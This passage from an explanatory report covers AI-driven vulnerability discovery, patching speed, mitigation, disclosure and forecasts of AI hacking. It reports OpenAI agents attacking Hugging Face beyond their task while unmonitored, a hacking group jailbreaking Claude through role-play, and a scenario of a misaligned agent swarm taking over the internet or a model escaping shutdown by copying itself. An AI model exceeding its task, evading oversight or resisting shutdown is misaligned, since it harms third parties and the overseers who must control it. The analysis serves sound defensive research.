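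If an organization spreads installation evenly over 30 days across many machines, and the exploit appears after one day, 29/30 of the machines are still unpatched then. Those machines stay exposed for 14.5 days on average, so the average over all the machines is 29/30 × 14.5, or about 14.0 days. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, including an organization that takes three days.

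| Installation spread evenly over | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 24 hours | Exploit after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 14.0 days | 15.0 days |
| 3 days | 0 | 16 hours | 35.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 11.5 hours |

For the organization that takes a month to patch, nearly all the harm comes from the exploit time falling to 24 hours. The further fall to 30 minutes raises its average exposure by only about 7%. The organization that patches within a day still finishes just in time when the exploit time is 24 hours, but when it falls to 30 minutes, 98% of its machines are exposed for part of the day.

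The last step, the fall to 30 minutes, matters most to organizations that already patch fast, because they lose protection they had. It adds more exposure for the slow organization, about 23 hours against 11.5, but that organization's machines were already exposed for two weeks on average. An attacker looking for them would probably have found them by then, so one more day makes little difference.

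A slow organization still has a lot to gain from patching faster. Even if every exploit appeared after 30 minutes, finishing its patching in three days instead of 30 would cut its average exposure from 15 days to 1.5. An organization that already finishes in 24 hours could cut its average exposure from 11.5 hours to about 2.5 by finishing in six.

Organizations don't install patches at an even rate, and most flaws never get a working exploit. Careful organizations patch their internet-facing machines first, which reduces the danger faster than the averages suggest. But Qualys's data show a long tail of machines that go unpatched for months, which raises the average time to patch well above what an even spread over 30 days would give.

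### The case against haste

A faulty update can shut down a business even without an attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

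The update added data for recognizing attacks rather than patching a vulnerability. But it reached customers automatically, with no chance to test it first, as very fast patches would have to. Even customers who ran an older version of CrowdStrike's program for safety received the faulty data.

Selden cites a survey by the insurer Hiscox in which the average cyberattack cost a company about $52,000 and caused 32 hours of downtime. A bad update can easily do as much damage, and attackers never exploit most flaws. An organization that rushed every patch could lose more to faulty updates than it saved by preventing attacks. This is a good reason to test ordinary patches, but a much weaker reason to delay one for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

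Staged release reduces the conflict between speed and safety. The supplier or the customer sends an update to a small group of machines, checks that they still work, then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this method for such updates after the outage. If it had started with 1% of the computers and paused for two hours, the faulty update would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

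A two-hour pause after patching the first 1% of machines won't reveal every fault, especially one that appears only when the company closes its accounts at the end of the month. It also leaves the other 99% unpatched for those two hours. If the patch window is 24 hours, the organization can still finish in time as long as the rest of the installation is quick. If the window is 30 minutes, nearly every machine is exposed for at least an hour and a half. For most organizations, that is still short compared with the weeks they now take to patch.

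## What protects a system that cannot be patched in time?

The best protection for an unpatched program is to make it unreachable from the internet, as one Tallybox customer did with its invoice page. An organization whose own customers need to reach the program has to rely on filters, internal barriers and quick detection, each of which stops only some attacks. Many of these measures take longer to set up than an attack takes, so they mainly help organizations that already had them when the flaw became public.

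### Defenses that work without the patch

An administrator can close a page to outsiders in a few minutes, which protects it even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Employees at home can still get in through a gateway that checks who they are, but attackers know that the gateway itself is then exposed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to secure the equipment at the edge of their networks first, according to SC Media's *NCSC warns AI accelerates vulnerability discovery, prompting urgent patch wave*. Closing the page doesn't stop a malicious attachment that an employee opens inside the office, and a shop can't close its checkout page because customers need it to buy things.

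A web application firewall, the kind of filter that stopped at least one PaperCut attack, can work almost as fast, because a provider such as Cloudflare can apply a new rule for all its customers within minutes. But somebody first has to know what the attack looks like, and attackers can often rewrite a request so that it no longer matches the rule. Some attacks also look like ordinary traffic. If a criminal requests another company's invoice from Tallybox in the same form that company would use, the filter can't detect the theft, because only Tallybox's records show whose invoice it is.

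Dividing a network means putting barriers between groups of machines, so that the web server can reach the invoices but not the payroll. The barriers don't protect the first machine an intruder breaks into. Staff can cut off a single server in minutes, but dividing a whole company's network can take months because they have to find out which programs depend on each other. An intruder can also use any connection the business needs, such as PaperCut's link to the user accounts.

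Limiting privileges does something similar within one machine. If a program can only read invoices, an intruder who takes it over gets only the invoices, whereas with PaperCut he got the whole server. Changing a program's rights takes minutes, plus the time to find out what no longer works. Limited rights don't help if the criminal wants the invoices, or if he has another exploit that raises an ordinary account's rights, like the ones Mythos Preview wrote for eight Windows flaws.

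Detection software looks for suspicious behavior, such as an invoice program reading password files, so it can catch exploits for unknown flaws. When a nine-year-old Linux flaw became public in 2026, Cloudflare's existing detection could recognize the exploit within minutes, and its customers were not harmed, according to Resilient Cyber.

Detecting an attack helps only if someone acts on it. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that warns organizations about flaws in their systems. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that defenders detected the attack after 19 minutes but did not begin to respond for 19 hours, and needed another nine to contain it. Even detection within 19 minutes would have been too late at the American high school where the PaperCut agents took over the network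 in seven. Software can isolate a suspicious machine within seconds, but it will sometimes isolate a healthy one, and it may miss an intruder whose stolen password makes the activity look normal.

Backups let an organization rebuild machines that ransomware has made unusable. Rebuilding can take days, and it works only if the intruder couldn't reach the backups, so careful organizations keep a copy disconnected from the network. Backups can't undo the theft of data. Restoring a backup may also bring back the vulnerable version of Tallybox, which staff then have to patch or close off before they reconnect the server.

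### The case for mitigation first

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in Dublin in November 2026 that organizations "can't patch their way out of AI". Coker reports that O'Brien relied on the Zero Day Clock, which lists the average time to exploit as a week in 2025 and a day in 2026, with an estimate of a minute for 2027. O'Brien advised organizations to measure how long they take to mitigate instead of how long they take to patch.

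The one-minute figure is an extrapolation from a dashboard with the weaknesses described earlier, but O'Brien's argument doesn't depend on it, because zero-days already leave no time to patch. He recommends five measures that an organization can take before it hears of any flaw:

- block programs that behave suspiciously
- let only approved programs run
- give every AI agent and access token as few rights as possible
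- inspect data before it leaves a device
- tie each agent's actions to a named person

Symantec sells security software, so it stands to gain from some of this advice. The last measure applies to an organization's own agents and wouldn't hinder an attacker's. None of the five measures reduces the number of programs that outsiders can reach.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argued in the podcast *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (Wilson and Gray, 2026) that patching faster would help organizations only up to a point, and that they also needed fewer internet-facing systems and better decisions about how to build their networks. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that he blames the problem partly on an industry that put short-term gains first.

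*NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that the warning Whitehouse wrote for the NCSC in May also recommends automatic updates. This is better advice than O'Brien's suggestion to stop measuring patching times, because a mitigation leaves the flaw in place and every later attacker can look for a way around it. Mitigation and patching also work well together. If the wholesaler closes its invoice page ten minutes after the advisory and installs the patch three days later, outsiders have ten minutes to attack instead of three days. The NCSC's judgment that good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn also favors doing both.

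### Why Chrome can update itself and a library can't

A program with automatic updates regularly checks its maker's server for a new version, uses a digital signature to verify that the file is genuine, and installs it without anyone having to read an advisory or wait for a meeting.

This works well for Google's Chrome because Google controls the whole browser and how it reaches users. Everyone's copy is nearly identical, restarting takes seconds, and Google can try an update on a small share of users first. By August 2026 Google was patching Chrome twice a week, and its AI had found a 13-year-old flaw in the browser, as Constantin (2026) reports in *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down*. But an update takes effect only after a restart, so someone who leaves the browser open can stay vulnerable for days.

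A library is code that programmers build into their own products. Madhavapeddy considered releasing fixes for libraries continuously, as Google does for Chrome. But unlike Chrome, which is a single program, a library may be built into a hundred products that its maintainers don't control, according to the summary of his argument in tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*.

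Suppose Tallybox uses a free library to draw its invoices. When the library's maintainers fix a flaw, Tallybox's maker has to build the new version into its product, check that the invoices still come out right, and release an update. Its twenty thousand customers can't install the fix until then. If the firm takes two weeks and the customers take another two, automatic updates for customers would cut the delay from four weeks to two. The firm may need longer if changes in the library mean it has to rewrite some of its own code.

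Accepting every new version of the library automatically would be risky for the firm because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions. According to Resilient Cyber, on May 11, 2026, a group released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which programmers use to build websites, in six minutes. These versions contained a program that stole access keys. Anyone who updated immediately was at risk, and waiting a day or two would have given others time to notice the problem. A short delay is therefore reasonable for libraries unless the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are likely to use soon.

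### How many flaws has AI found and fixed?

AI can search software for flaws before release, write patches and help test them. It has made the most progress on searching.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source programs, without human help, for flaws the organizers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for those. The planted flaws were easy to score because the organizers already knew the right answers.

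Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender writes software patches. Google said in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that a person had reviewed each one before submission.

Microsoft's MDASH uses more than 100 AI agents. Some search the code, some debate whether an attacker could use a suspected flaw, and others merge duplicate findings or try to trigger the flaw. In May 2026 Resilient Cyber reported that MDASH had found 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networks and logins, four of them critical. Triggering the flaw is probably the most useful step for programmers, because it filters out false alarms before anyone has to read them.

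The largest numbers come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has given selected organizations access to Claude Mythos since April 2026. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

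| Project | Found | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, August 2025 | 54 planted flaws | 54 | 43 (80%) |
| CodeMender, to October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 72 fixes |
| MDASH, May 2026 | 16 | 16 | Not stated |
| Glasswing partners, April–July 2026 | Not stated | At least 129,000 | Not stated |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to November 2, 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed (94%) | 629 of 5,087 reported (12%) |

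The last row shows backlogs in both review and patching. People had reviewed about one candidate in six, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The patched share has barely changed since May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put it at 14% (75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws).

Companies that fix their own software have done much better. Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who have to check strangers' reports and coordinate releases. The difference suggests that open-source projects are short of maintainers' time rather than AI that can write patches.

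Bruce Schneier objected in May that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published more, but the numbers are still in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. Anthropic keeps a flaw's identity out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Even if 629 is right, it is a small share of the flaws.

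The 94% confirmation rate means less than it seems to because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also overrates severity. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

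VulnCheck has linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two, or 0.45%. It treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, which may be right. But the number would also be low if Glasswing, which aims to have flaws fixed before anyone attacks them, were succeeding. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced the risk enough.

AI-written patches need checking too. Veracode, a security company, found that about 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk, according to The Hacker News. That figure covers AI-written code in general, and a patch is usually smaller and easier to test. The obvious test is to rerun the exploit, but that doesn't show whether a slightly different exploit would work. PHP needed a new fix in November for a similar reason.

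A second model can help with the review. tl;dr sec describes an experiment by the company Greptile on 500 code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code and 500 written with OpenAI's Codex. Each model caught more of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own.

### Why faster discovery can add to the work

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until someone reproduces it, checks whether it is already known, and designs, tests and releases a patch. Customers then have to install the patch, with the delays described earlier. If only the search gets faster, the people responsible for the later steps have more work to do.

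The six outside security firms that check Anthropic's open-source findings can't keep up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people reviewed about 6,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months. At that pace, reviewing the more than 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported by November would take over two years, even if Claude found no more. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates, and its count of patched flaws rose by 208.

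Maintainers also get many reports that the senders haven't checked. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) says that by May, several programs that pay for bug reports had shut down or had banned AI-written reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports on popular open-source projects, had been paused since March and had cut its rewards by up to 75%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

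Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) gets vulnerability reports to willing projects faster by sending them without human review, which leaves the projects to check the reports themselves. It is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of the file-transfer program curl rejected 19 of its 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to judge nine. Other researchers had already searched curl heavily with AI, so most projects would probably get more useful reports than curl did.

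The extra work could be temporary. Each good patch removes a flaw from old code, and a maker that scans new code before release can fix flaws without asking customers to install a patch later. Anthropic therefore expects software to become much safer eventually. That is plausible for Firefox or Windows, which have paid staff, but much less likely for programs that nobody maintains, because attackers can use the flaws that are found and no one will write the patches.

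### Should disclosure rules change?

Embargoes on software flaws usually last at most 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic explains, finders disclose the flaw about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to update. This delay protects users less if attackers can find the flaw on their own or from a rumor.

One option is to shorten embargoes. This is attractive because different people often find the same flaw independently. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. But a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and the PHP fix took about ten. If the embargo ends before the patch is ready, attackers learn about the flaw while users still have nothing to install.

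Projects can also hide the fix until release. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, offers temporary private copies for this, but tl;dr sec notes that they cut maintainers off from their usual automatic tests, which makes a faulty patch more likely. Some software makers go further and never announce the flaw. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic twice fixed a flaw in the protective barrier around its Claude Code program without a public notice. Users then can't tell that an update is urgent or that they should check for a break-in. Attackers can still find the flaw by using AI to compare the old and new versions, so staying silent may mainly keep defenders from learning about it.

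A third proposal is to tell network providers about a flaw first, as the PHP team did, so they can block attacks before it becomes public. This protects many sites at once, but it doesn't help a site that has no such provider or stop an attack that a filter can't recognize. Open-source projects generally have no network of their own on which to apply filtering rules. Telling more companies also makes a leak like the one in the PHP case more likely.

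Early filtering seems the most useful of these changes for popular web software, where a few providers can protect a large share of sites. It would do little to protect a library inside an office program or a hospital scanner. For those, getting patches ready sooner would help more than changing the announcement date.

### Can AI companies slow attackers down?

AI companies can refuse to help with hacking, or help only people they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted professionals can apply for three levels of wider access.

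Anthropic tested the restrictions on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 cybersecurity tasks. The Hacker News reports that the ordinary version blocked all 50 at the first request and the version for defensive work blocked 46. The version for people who test systems by attacking them blocked none and completed 34, as many as were completed with no safeguards. The blocks therefore work against direct requests but may work less well against disguised ones. Resilient Cyber describes a Chinese hacking group that got help by having the model play a role. Criminals can also buy illegally resold access.

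Restrictions also hinder defenders. When Claude refused to help Madhavapeddy, he switched to an open-weight model, and an attacker could do the same.

Any limits on an open-weight model have to be built into the model itself, because the developer doesn't control the copies. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

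The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain. The removal doubled the model's failures from 9.5% of the test to 19%, which could matter in an attack with many steps, although agents can retry a failed step with little effort. The effect was probably small because hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The model's weights have been public since November 4 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), so someone with enough computing power and expertise could train the removed material back in.

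Restricting access to the best models can still delay their use by attackers. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network. Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both completed the whole attack, and the firm expects most models to be able to do so within six months, according to tl;dr sec. If that forecast is roughly right, limits on the leading models give defenders months rather than years. Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in that time, but many volunteer projects would still be working through the reports they already have. The limits made little difference to the PaperCut operator, whose cheap open-weight model was good enough for the job.

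## Will AI be able to hack everything, and how soon?

AI can probably already find an exploitable flaw in most software. Criminals using AI will probably break into many more organizations in 2027 than in 2026. But most organizations will probably avoid a serious break-in that year, and a takeover of the whole internet is very unlikely.

### Three meanings of "everything"

Wong's title could mean that AI can find a flaw in most software, that attackers with AI could break into most connected systems, or that they will. On the day of disclosure, for example, all 20,000 Tallybox customers have the flaw. Suppose 12,000 of them leave the invoice page open to the internet with no filter that stops the attack, so a criminal could break into any of those. If criminals break into 300 before the others patch, they have hacked 1.5% of all customers.

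To test the first meaning, researchers could run a strong model on a random sample of programs and count those in which it finds an exploitable flaw. There is already a great deal of evidence, but most of it comes from programs that researchers picked for their importance. To test the second, they would need a random sample of organizations that let testers attack them with AI agents while the normal defenses are running. Booz Allen's test used a single artificial network, and the PaperCut operator attacked only servers that were open to the internet. To test the third, they would have to count actual victims, including those that never notice, and divide by the number of organizations.

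Small risks can add up. If a company's products had ten flaws a year like the one in Tallybox, each with an independent 1.5% chance of letting criminals in, its yearly risk would be about 14%. With 50 such flaws, it would be 53%. So if exploited flaws became several times more common in the products a typical company uses, most companies could be hacked without any single unstoppable attack. Google counted 141 exploited flaws across all products in the first eight months of 2026, and any one company uses only some of those products.

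### The alarmed forecasts

On June 22, 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," says NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies expected the hacking skills of the best restricted models to become broadly available within the year. This forecast about who will have the tools has held up fairly well. By November, anyone could download a Chinese model that scored 81% on a hacking test.

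In *The Defender's Window*, published in August, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that attackers would soon be able to find old flaws in many existing systems, because open-weight models were only a few months behind the best ones. He had asked OpenAI's own model to check his simple personal website, and it found 13 problems in 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. Many of the 13 probably couldn't be exploited on their own, so finding them wouldn't necessarily let an attacker break in. Brockman thinks the internet can become safer than it has ever been if companies fix the basics and give their security teams AI.

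Later that month, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that the letter had more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in September. He started from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could, in 6 to 12 months, take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a large group of hijacked devices that obey an attacker's remote commands. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He uses this worry to argue that AI companies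 should slow down to prevent such an attack.

The two October forecasts came within a week of the PHP patches. Mowshowitz reported that many people at a small conference expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. Some feared that people would have to assume an attacker controlled any online phone. Mowshowitz recommended basic preparations but no panic. Five days later, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that there was a strong possibility that AI would make the internet as we know it unusable "in a matter of months".

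In *Hack Apocalypse Now*, Krugman (2026) says he is not a technologist and relies on Mowshowitz and the technology writer Azeem Azhar, so his forecast is not independent. He adds his own rough estimate, without showing the calculation, that the open internet raised GDP by about 10% and that a more closed one would lose part of that gain. He worries more about the transition. If people could no longer buy plane tickets safely online, they would need travel agents, most of whom have gone out of business.

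| Forecast | Made in | What it predicts | Time allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | June 2026 | AI transforms attack and defense | "Months" | None |
| Brockman | August 2026 | Attackers can find old flaws in many systems | "Soon" | Safer internet if defenders act quickly |
| Amodei | September 2026 | A swarm could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Much greater ability, no better alignment |
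| Conference, in Mowshowitz | October 2026 | A severely hostile internet | April to October 2027 | None reported |
| Krugman | October 2026 | The internet as we know it becomes unusable | "Months" | Called a strong possibility |

Only the last three come close to "everything", and only Amodei's describes one attacker doing it all.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning". In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), he objects that it doesn't explain how the agents would break in, or how the botnet would survive and escape the police. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify points out that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, so no single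 method works on all of it. Dhamani also asks what "take over" would mean in practice.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm of 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie*, on his blog MalwareTech (2026), that fast automatic attacks are nothing new and that ordinary defenses can cope with them. His evidence comes from earlier worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. One in 2003 doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds. At that rate one infected machine becomes a thousand in 85 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every machine with the flaw it used. WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers. Hutchins adds that a language model is one of the slowest forms of automation, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

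But each of those worms could use only the methods built into it, and WannaCry contained a switch that let Hutchins stop its ransomware. An agent that met a patched machine could look for another flaw, as Alex Stamos argued in Wong's August essay. A swarm could also get around the differences between networks by breaking into a few software suppliers that everyone uses, as Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel suggests in Sabin's article. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists such common-mode failures among the internet's features. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 gives an idea of one supplier's reach.

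The critics' best reply is that a swarm of agents needs a model and expensive computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once its owner has hijacked the devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the model belongs to a company, the company can monitor its use and cut the attackers off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the computers to run it.

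An AI company can control the agents on its own computers only if somebody monitors the agents. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers when they reached Hugging Face, after many weeks in which apparently nobody was monitoring them. Saxe also doubts that computing costs will hold attackers back for long. A hobbyist can already buy a machine that runs a model close to the best ones at home, and Saxe expects fairly good hacking models to run on modest computers in 12 to 18 months.

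Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "a zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves onto other people's computers, because running them takes what is effectively a supercomputer. He was answering a former Anthropic employee who said a model could escape being unplugged this way. Tait is probably right about today's largest models, but a botnet doesn't need a copy of the model on every device, because one model on a few rented servers could direct simple malware on millions of cameras.

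A large botnet run by agents is therefore plausible in 2027. Taking over the whole internet and keeping it would be harder, because network companies could block the botnet's traffic, police could seize its servers, and the owners of important systems could disconnect them. The swarm would also need a goal that required controlling the whole internet, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only looking for answers to a test.

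### Does AI favor defenders?

Saxe thinks that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. A software maker can run every AI tool on its code before releasing it, so attackers can search only for the flaws that remain. AI can also monitor networks. Software has long flagged suspicious events, but a person has to check each one, and even the largest internet companies have only dozens of people to do this. Tens of thousands of AI agents could check everything. Because attackers still rely mostly on tricking people and on known flaws, Saxe thinks the US government was wrong to delay the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 earlier in 2026.

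Renaud Feil, who runs the French security-testing company Synacktiv, reaches a similar view from an old saying among hackers that offense takes skill and defense takes money. In *AI, hacking and the end of the world*, Feil (2026) reasons that one might expect AI to help defense, because it costs money and replaces skill. He then asks why the big AI companies, which have plenty of money and skill, still make basic security mistakes. A village school has neither, and AI gives skill to anyone who wants to attack it.

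That is close to the view of Robert Lee (not the Lee at SANS), who heads Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment. In *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), he told the Financial Times that defense was doable and that defenders could win, but added, "Are we going to? No." He thinks the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but greater than most of them realize, and that talk of worst cases distracts from it. Lee and Saxe can both be right, since Lee is describing what defenders do and Saxe what they could do. Saxe also says that defenders' use of AI is slow and full of obstacles. The patching delays described earlier support Lee, at least for the next year or two.

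Attackers can also do great harm without hacking most things. Wilson reports that experts say the balance has shifted most in attacks on industrial equipment, which used to take specialists and months of planning. In 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in hundreds of European supermarket freezers. Saxe recalls that a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid cut power to a couple of hundred thousand people for about four hours, until the operators switched to manual control. AI agents might let an attacker do that in a hundred places at once during a war. But manual controls would limit the damage where they still exist and somebody knows how to use them.

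### What limits attackers when exploits are cheap?

An exploit that costs $2,000 to write and works on 1,000 servers costs $2 per victim, so making it free would save a criminal almost nothing. The expensive part is the work on each victim, such as finding out whether it can pay, taking over enough of its network to hurt it, negotiating and laundering the money. Criminals divide this work. Saxe describes some groups that write ransomware, some that sell access to networks, and some that buy both and demand the ransom.

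Suppose a gang spends 40 hours on each victim, including ten breaking in. If AI cuts those ten hours to zero, the gang can handle a third more victims. To handle three times as many, it has to cut the whole job to about 13 hours. Saxe uses tripling as a rough guide because he thinks coding agents have made programmers about three times as productive. AI could plausibly do much of the remaining work too, including reading stolen files to find the valuable ones and writing to victims in their own language. But the PaperCut operator's agents took over the whole network at only a few of the organizations they broke into, so breaking in was not the bottleneck in that campaign.

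Cheaper attacks also make smaller victims profitable. A small firm that would pay an attacker $1,000 is safe if the attack costs $5,000, but becomes a target if it costs $500. This is probably the main way AI could bring the third meaning of "everything" closer, because small organizations are numerous and badly defended. Saxe gives the example of a regional hospital network whose security team is one or two IT workers.

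For now, most criminals don't need new exploits. Hutchins told Wilson that they won't spend time and money on zero-days "if they can just get in for free with phishing", which means tricking people into giving away their passwords. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. Saxe thinks the extra damage has been small so far, because emails in bad English already fooled enough people. He also warns that criminal gangs, like other businesses, may simply be slow to adopt new technology.

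Large hacking operations attract the police. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on Amodei's warning. A criminal who hacked everything would have every police force in the world looking for him. Many gangs work from countries that won't arrest them as long as they attack only foreigners, but an attack on everything would hit those countries too.

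The figures for extortion, in which criminals steal data for sale or ransom, don't yet show AI overcoming these limits. The security company Orange Cyberdefense, cited by Wilson, tracked about 1,500 cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, growing an average of 36% a year. It counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a monthly rate 41% above 2025's, so growth was only slightly faster than before. The number of active gangs rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025, so the average number of cases per gang rose only from about 45 to 62 a year. Orange found no case in which AI had run the attack by itself. But the count stops before October, and it would include PaperCut's victims only if somebody had also tried to extort them.

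Money and arrest matter much less to governments. Hutchins suspects the strongest ones are stockpiling zero-days for later. Saxe expects weaker states and armed groups to gain the most, since they can now use agents instead of training hackers for ten years. Fear of retaliation restrains states in peacetime but may not during a war. A misaligned swarm wouldn't need to be paid either, so none of these limits rules out Amodei's scenario.

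### Who gains from alarm?

AI companies gain from the belief that their models are extraordinarily powerful and that only AI can stop AI. Brockman's advice to defenders recommends several OpenAI products, though it mentions that competitors exist. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* presents the company's automated "Defense Factory" for finding and fixing flaws. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* mocks this in its title but concedes that Brockman might be right. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher, and recalls in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (Häggström, 2026) comparing OpenAI to a drug company that releases a virus and then offers the cure.

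Amodei's interests are mixed. He gave his warning while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Krugman jokes that the danger of human extinction is apparently a reason to buy them. But in his essay Amodei also asks for limits on how fast companies, including Anthropic, improve their models, and those limits could cost Anthropic a lot.

Most of the skeptics quoted above sell security products, training or advice, and "use established controls" is good advice that also suits their businesses. Still, security companies usually profit from fear, which makes their staff slightly more credible when they say that a threat is exaggerated. As an example of vendors exaggerating a threat, Hutchins cites the weeks they spent discussing "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a New York University research project that nobody had used in an attack.

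Writers looking for readers can exaggerate too. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) criticizes an October article by the AI commentator Gary Marcus for conflating separate reports about banks, Japan and refrigerators. But an exaggerated warning may still do some good. Feil recalls an old claim that hackers could break the internet in 30 minutes, which was meant to attract attention and which, he says, alerted the US government.

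### Can the old flaws run out?

A program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders could in principle remove them all. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* argues that a system built by an ideal defender would leave even an ideal attacker with nothing to exploit. How close real software gets depends on how fast programmers add new flaws:

flaws next year = flaws now × (1 − share removed) + flaws added

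If the share of flaws removed and the number added stay the same, the total settles at the number added divided by the share removed. The table shows a hypothetical program that starts with 1,000 flaws and loses half of its remaining flaws each year.

| New flaws a year | After 1 year | After 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 530 | 178 | 60 |
| 100 | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| 300 | 800 | 650 | 600 |

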